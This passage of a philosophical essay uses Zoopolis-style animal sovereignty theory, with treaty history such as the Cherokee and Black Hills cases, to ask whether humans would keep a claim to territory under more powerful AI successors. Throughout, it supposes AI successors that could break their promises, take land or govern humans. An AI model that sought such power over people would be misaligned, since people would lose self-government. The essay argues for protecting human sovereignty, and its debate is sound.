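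The promises still had some effect, though often very late. In 1980 the Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, plus interest, to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877 after another gold rush. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Court held that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma, so the government had to keep its promise for the purposes of criminal law. But the Court also accepted that Congress could abolish the reservation if it said so clearly.

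Protected areas are the closest thing wild animals have to guaranteed territory. In 2019 Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues reported in *Science* that governments had weakened, shrunk or abolished protected areas 3,749 times in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments had removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Spain, and relaxed the rules in another 1.66 million. About 62% of the cases involved industrial-scale extraction or development.

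These figures are less bleak than they sound, because governments were protecting far more land than they were giving up. The area removed was under 3% of the roughly 20 million square kilometres of land that had some form of protection by 2018. Neglect seems to be a larger problem than abolition. A reserve can keep its legal status for a century while losing much of what it was created to protect. Another study in *Science*, by Kendall Jones and colleagues in 2018, found that about a third of protected land, some 6 million square kilometres, was under intense human pressure such as farming, roads and towns.

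Human history shows that a clear promise and a favourable court ruling can fail when the stronger party wants the land and nobody with power will enforce them. Promises can also give later generations something to appeal to. Donaldson and Kymlicka acknowledge that settler states have violated the Two Row Wampum and the Dish with One Spoon in many ways, but they still use both as models. They see treaties as relationships that the parties must keep renewing, and they expect smaller communities to regain authority gradually by finding gaps in the power of existing states.

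This history is much weaker evidence about AI successors. Georgia's settlers wanted farmland and gold, and they could vote. Successors might want neither, and their policy might not change with each new government. If they could show people how they made decisions, their promises might be easier to check than a politician's. But successors might also be worse. The Cherokee had allies like Worcester, who lived among them and went to prison on their behalf, and the Tswana chiefs could appeal to British churchgoers. Nobody knows whether humans would find such allies among their successors. The cases also all involve humans, who share most of their needs and feelings, so they cannot show how often powerful agents in general break their promises.

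One part of the Cherokee case may carry over to AI successors, because it depends more on the balance of power than on human nature. The United States made its guarantee to the Cherokee in 1791, when it was a young country that wanted peace on its frontier. Forty years later it was much stronger and had less reason to keep the guarantee. Humans would similarly have the most influence over the terms while they were still deciding how to build their successors, before the successors became more powerful. The terms would then last only if the successors still accepted them once humans could no longer insist on them.

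## In what other ways do humans differ from wild animals in this comparison?

Humans differ from wild animals in several ways that affect how well the argument for sovereignty carries over. One is that humans could at least try to agree on terms with AI successors while still building them, whereas the hogfish of the Belize reef could never bargain with humans. Most of the differences strengthen the human claim, but usually with some drawback. The points about AI successors are inferences, except where a named author makes them.

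### Making promises

Donaldson and Kymlicka think that wild animals can express what they want. In *Animals and the Right to Politics with Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka*, a conversation with Hirtenfelder (2026), Kymlicka says that people should notice how animals make proposals and how they accept or refuse human ones. In sanctuaries for formerly farmed animals, for instance, the residents' behaviour may show that they want a larger pond or more shelter from the heat. But unlike humans, geese that leave a field beside a runway can't promise that they, or goslings that haven't hatched, will stay away next spring.

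A human government can sign a treaty, pass a law to carry it out, and expect the next government to comply. Successors would therefore have something to gain from recognising human governments, because a promise not to sabotage a power station, for example, is useful only if whoever makes it can keep it.

This ability also makes humans eligible for the joint authorship of law that Bauböck denies to wild animals. He adds that states share equally in making law despite huge inequalities in wealth and power. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, the same as India. On this view, weakness would not disqualify humans from making law with their successors, though it might stop them in practice. Bauböck warns that the present American administration is openly challenging this norm of equality even among humans.

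Successors might say that humans know too little to take part. Bauböck makes a similar argument about domesticated animals and national politics. Holding office takes demanding abilities that humans aren't born with, but political education can give every citizen a minimum level of them. Human legislators already rely on advisers when they vote on reactor safety and banking rules that they only partly understand. This would work less well if the only competent advisers were the successors.

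Humans can also take part in politics, which would matter if they lived under the successors' government. Bauböck thinks that denizenship suits liminal animals such as coyotes, but notes that political theorists, including Michael Walzer and Joseph Carens, regard it as a problem for humans unless it offers a path to citizenship. Successors could not justly leave people as permanent residents with no prospect of a vote, even if that arrangement is good for liminal animals.

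However, people who can make agreements can also make bad ones. A small faction of Cherokee, for example, signed away the whole nation's land. Wild animals can't be tricked into signing away their habitat, so humans would need safeguards that animals don't, such as independent advice, time to reconsider, and clear rules about who may sign.

### Grandjean's objection from innocence

Grandjean thinks that animals cannot be citizens because they are innocent. A cat that takes a blackbird from its nest has not done wrong, since it can't answer for what it does. Cats could never fulfil the duties of citizens, and the word "citizenship" would lose its meaning without duties. He extends this to relations between communities, arguing that international justice makes full sense only between equals in responsibility, "at least potentially".

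The objection doesn't apply to human societies, whether or not it succeeds against animals. A government that breaks a treaty can explain itself, admit the breach and pay compensation. The word "potentially" also covers children, who will be able to answer for themselves later, but it awkwardly seems to exclude people with the most severe permanent disabilities.

Grandjean's view also limits what successors could claim because of their intelligence. He denies that responsibility depends on cognitive ability, and he says that an extraterrestrial intelligence far superior to ours but entirely irresponsible would have no more rights than an oyster. Successors could be much better than humans at physics without being any more responsible for telling a lie. But if they foresaw more of the consequences of their actions, they would probably be responsible for more.

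Humans could lose things through their own fault, whereas a wolf pack can't forfeit territory by breaking an agreement. If Ohio agreed not to attack the successors' computers and then attacked them, the successors could fairly impose a penalty, perhaps including inspections inside Ohio. But it is hard to see how one breach could justify taking the whole state, especially from residents who had no part in it.

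### Humans made the AI

AI successors would have a different history with humans than humans have with wild animals, because people built the first AI systems, and many of those systems learned from enormous collections of human writing. Wild animals did not design humans. Humans do descend from wild animals, but hardly anyone thinks this puts them in debt to today's chimpanzees.

Humans could have obligations to the successors they built. The closest case in the theory is domestication, which is why Donaldson and Kymlicka think people owe citizenship to animals such as dogs. AI systems with experiences of their own would have a similar history, since people would have built them to work, in a society where they had nowhere else to go. They could then claim membership in human society and a fair share of its benefits.

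That would weaken the human claim to keep AI successors out, because some of them would have as good a claim to live in Ohio as a dairy cow has to live on a farm. That claim would not entitle them to remove anybody else. But AI citizens who could copy themselves might soon outnumber human voters, and humans could lose control of Ohio without an invasion. Humans might then need to claim self-government as a distinct people within a larger state. Donaldson and Kymlicka note that Quebec and Scotland have made such claims.

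If the successors had no experiences, humans would owe them nothing of this kind. Humans might still want to know which successors had experiences before deciding who could vote.

It is less clear that the successors would owe humans anything for having made them. Grown children often owe their parents some gratitude, but usually because the parents wanted them to have good lives, whereas companies mostly build AI systems to sell services. Most of the people whose writing the systems learned from did not know they were helping, and some have sued over it. Those writers may have a claim to payment, though not to territory, and successors might inherit the obligation to pay along with the companies' assets, as a firm that buys another takes on its debts.

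Humans also have good reason not to base their claim to territory on AI's gratitude for being created. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal and drive away visitors, have built no computers and written nothing for AI to learn from. If humans had earned their territory by creating AI, the Sentinelese would have the weakest claim. Under the theory in *Zoopolis*, they have one of the strongest, because they live apart, govern themselves, and plainly want outsiders to stay away.

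Learning from human culture might still help successors understand human claims. Successors that had read human laws, novels and complaints would know what losing a home means to people, whereas humans have to infer from an otter's behaviour what its river means to it. This understanding would not guarantee that successors treated people well, since the same writing also describes conquests in detail, often with approval.

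### Machines may not need what humans need

Humans and wild animals compete for much the same places, such as river valleys, coasts and fertile plains. The high-speed railway planned across the Frontenac Arch shows how hard it can be for humans to give way. Donaldson tells Hirtenfelder that the railway matters to Canada for several reasons, including environmental ones. She thinks the conflict can be overcome, but only if planners provide tunnels, overpasses and other crossings for animals from the start.

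Cochrane worries that sharing land with animals would most burden rural, coastal and Indigenous communities, some of which depend on hunting or fishing. AI successors don't eat, so they wouldn't go hungry if they had to leave a fishing ground alone. They could also put much of their industry where humans can't live. In one respect, then, humans have a stronger claim than wild animals, because successors would give up far less to respect it than humans would to respect the claim of wild animals.

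AI successors that stayed on Earth would still compete with humans for some land. A data centre that drew one gigawatt day and night would need about 100 square kilometres of solar farm, even in a sunny desert. Flat farmland near cities and power lines would also be convenient for solar farms. Successors that could build elsewhere would find it hard to argue that they needed this land, but they might often be tempted to take it for convenience.

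Because AI successors would have different needs from humans, they would also have one less reason for restraint. Donaldson and Kymlicka mention that many animals pollinate plants, spread seeds and filter water, which all animals depend on. So even humans who care nothing for bees have a selfish reason not to wipe them out. Successors that needed no crops or clean water would lack that reason, and they might even prefer a world with less oxygen and moisture, since both corrode metal. Humans would then have to rely mainly on the successors' respect for their claim to sovereignty.

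The Dish with One Spoon, one of the two treaties that Donaldson and Kymlicka use as models, would therefore fit the successors less well, because it concerns peoples who all eat from the same land. The other, the Two Row Wampum, might fit better. It depicts a European ship and a Haudenosaunee canoe travelling down the same river, and according to the Onondaga Nation, "Neither will attempt to steer the other's vessel". Two parties can accept that rule even if only one of them drinks from the river, though they would also need a rule against poisoning it.

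### Readers who may not share the premises

*Zoopolis* is written for readers who already believe in human rights and self-government. Donaldson and Kymlicka often start from something these readers accept about humans and ask why it should apply only to humans. For instance, if Japan may not take over Honduras, why may humans take over a reef? This argument would not persuade a successor that saw nothing wrong with taking over Honduras.

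Cochrane argues that people will accept the burdens of sharing politics with animals only if they come to feel solidarity with them. He thinks societies can cultivate this feeling, as states once built national loyalty through shared languages, media and festivals. He also cites ecofeminists who hold that people are naturally inclined to identify with animals and that modern life suppresses this inclination. AI successors might have no natural inclination to identify with humans.

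Humans could make solidarity easier, however, because they can return it. Some theorists think that solidarity requires reciprocity, which most animals can't offer. Cochrane disagrees, but reciprocity might still persuade a successor that was reluctant to accept the burdens of solidarity. For example, people could agree to use less electricity while the successors repaired a damaged grid, and the successors would know that the sacrifice was deliberate.

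Successors might also have principles of their own that humans could appeal to. If several successors lived near one another, they would probably want rules against seizing each other's sites. A successor that expected a stronger neighbour to respect its data centres would then have to explain why it need not respect human territory. A single successor without equals might never need such a rule.

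The comparison would also depend on whether the successors had subjective lives. If they had none, keeping them out of Ohio would harm only the beings they worked for, if any. Humans do lose something when they give up farmland for wild animals, so the human claim would meet less opposition than the animals' claim does. But it might be harder to make such successors care, since they would know about pain only from descriptions. They could still act on moral reasons, just as someone born deaf can learn that a noise will wake the neighbours and keep quiet for their sake.

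Donaldson and Kymlicka remark that "post-human" people, who vastly lengthen their lives or download their minds to computers, would need a new theory of justice. The remark is not about AI successors, but it applies quite naturally to ones that could copy themselves, pause for a century, or return from a backup. It is unclear, for example, what a right not to be killed would protect in a being with ten backups.

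Humans living under AI successors would still be embodied and mortal, so the reasons for protecting their territory would remain. A new theory would mainly have to cover what the successors owed one another and what humans owed the successors.

### From colonised peoples to animals and back

Sovereignty was a principle about human communities long before anyone applied it to wild animals, so applying the theory to humans under AI successors returns the principle to the kind of community it came from. When Donaldson and Kymlicka defend the human version in their reply, they refer readers to Kymlicka's 2001 book *Politics in the Vernacular*. In the GBS Schweiz interview, Kymlicka explains the injustice to wild animals by comparing it with the colonisation of indigenous peoples.

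Some of the peoples from whom the idea of sovereignty was borrowed might not accept the form in which it was applied back to humans. *First Nations, Citizenship and Animals* (Nadasdy 2016) describes recent land agreements in northern Canada that created a legal category of First Nation citizenship. Many people embrace this citizenship as part of their sovereignty, but others reject it as a colonial imposition. One mismatch is that First Nation ideas of political society include animals, while the legal category does not. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that any politics between species must be compatible with decolonisation, and that for the Indigenous peoples of the Great Lakes, animals form nations and are parties to the treaties. Those peoples had never limited political claims to humans, though extending such claims to animals may look bold in Western theory.

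Humans under AI successors could argue, legislate and sign treaties, as colonised peoples could, but like wild animals they would face a party whose reasoning they could barely follow.

### Do humans have a right to sovereignty "all the more"?

The comparison suggests a simple argument:

1. Communities of wild animals have a right to sovereignty, although they can't write laws or sign treaties.
2. Human communities have the interests that sovereignty protects, and they can write laws and sign treaties.
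3. These abilities don't weaken a community's claim, and may strengthen it.
4. Human communities therefore have a right to sovereignty all the more.

The first premise needs careful wording, because Donaldson and Kymlicka now argue that many animals do have politics. They describe a group of olive baboons that lost its dominant males to tuberculosis. The survivors, led by adult females, became more tolerant and cooperative, and taught these ways to young males who joined from elsewhere. The change outlasted every baboon that had lived through the outbreak. Cochrane doubts that animals accept authority in the full sense that political legitimacy requires. Even if Donaldson and Kymlicka are right, the baboons cannot put their arrangement into a treaty, so the example narrows the gap between humans and animals but does not weaken the human claim.

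The second premise supports only part of the conclusion. Humans have a stronger interest than most animals in making their own laws, but often a weaker one in staying in a particular place. So Ohioans could have a stronger right than the hogfish to govern themselves without having a greater need to stay exactly where they are. The third premise is usually true, but people who can keep treaties can also break them and lose some of what they gained.

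Many critics reject the first premise and still accept human sovereignty. Milburn can do so because, like Ladwig, he bases sovereignty partly on the capacity for moral learning. Bauböck treats human states as equal lawmakers without extending this to wild animals. Hooley objects that sovereignty is a poor fit for the unique interests of wild animals, but this objection doesn't apply to human states. The argument is unnecessary for such readers, because someone who is sure that Canadians have a right to sovereignty but doubts that caribou do won't become surer of the first claim by learning that it follows from the second.

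### What the detour through animals adds

Most arguments for human sovereignty assume that the parties can make law together, or at least that each is plainly capable of politics. The claim in *Zoopolis* does not depend on political achievement, so it would hold even if the successors did not regard what a human parliament does as real lawmaking. Humans would have no reason to give up their stronger arguments, but they could still make this claim if the successors dismissed the others.

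The stronger party has dismissed such arguments before. E-International Relations' *Colonial Animality* quotes the political scientist Claire Jean Kim on English colonists' view of the indigenous peoples of North America: "They knew Indians were men but they thought them animal-like men". According to Kim, this view helped the colonists justify taking the land and clearing people off it, much as they killed wolves and cut down forests. The most direct reply is that the colonists were wrong about the people. But their excuse also relied on the idea that anyone could take land from animals. If wolves had had a recognised right to their territory, likening people to wolves would not have justified taking the people's land.

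Successors could also classify humans as animals, and they would have a better case than the colonists did, since humans are animals and the gap in intelligence would be real. A human claim to sovereignty that depended on a sharp line between people and animals would then be hard to defend. Someone who thought that wild animals had sovereignty could accept the classification and still object to humans losing their territory.

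Anyone who relies on the theory against AI successors would also have to accept its consequences for human conduct. A government that did so could not consistently go on draining wetlands and building roads through the territory of wolves and moose. People who want human sovereignty without these duties can defend it on other grounds, such as the capacity for moral learning or lawmaking, but they would then have to hope the successors agreed that humans had enough of it.
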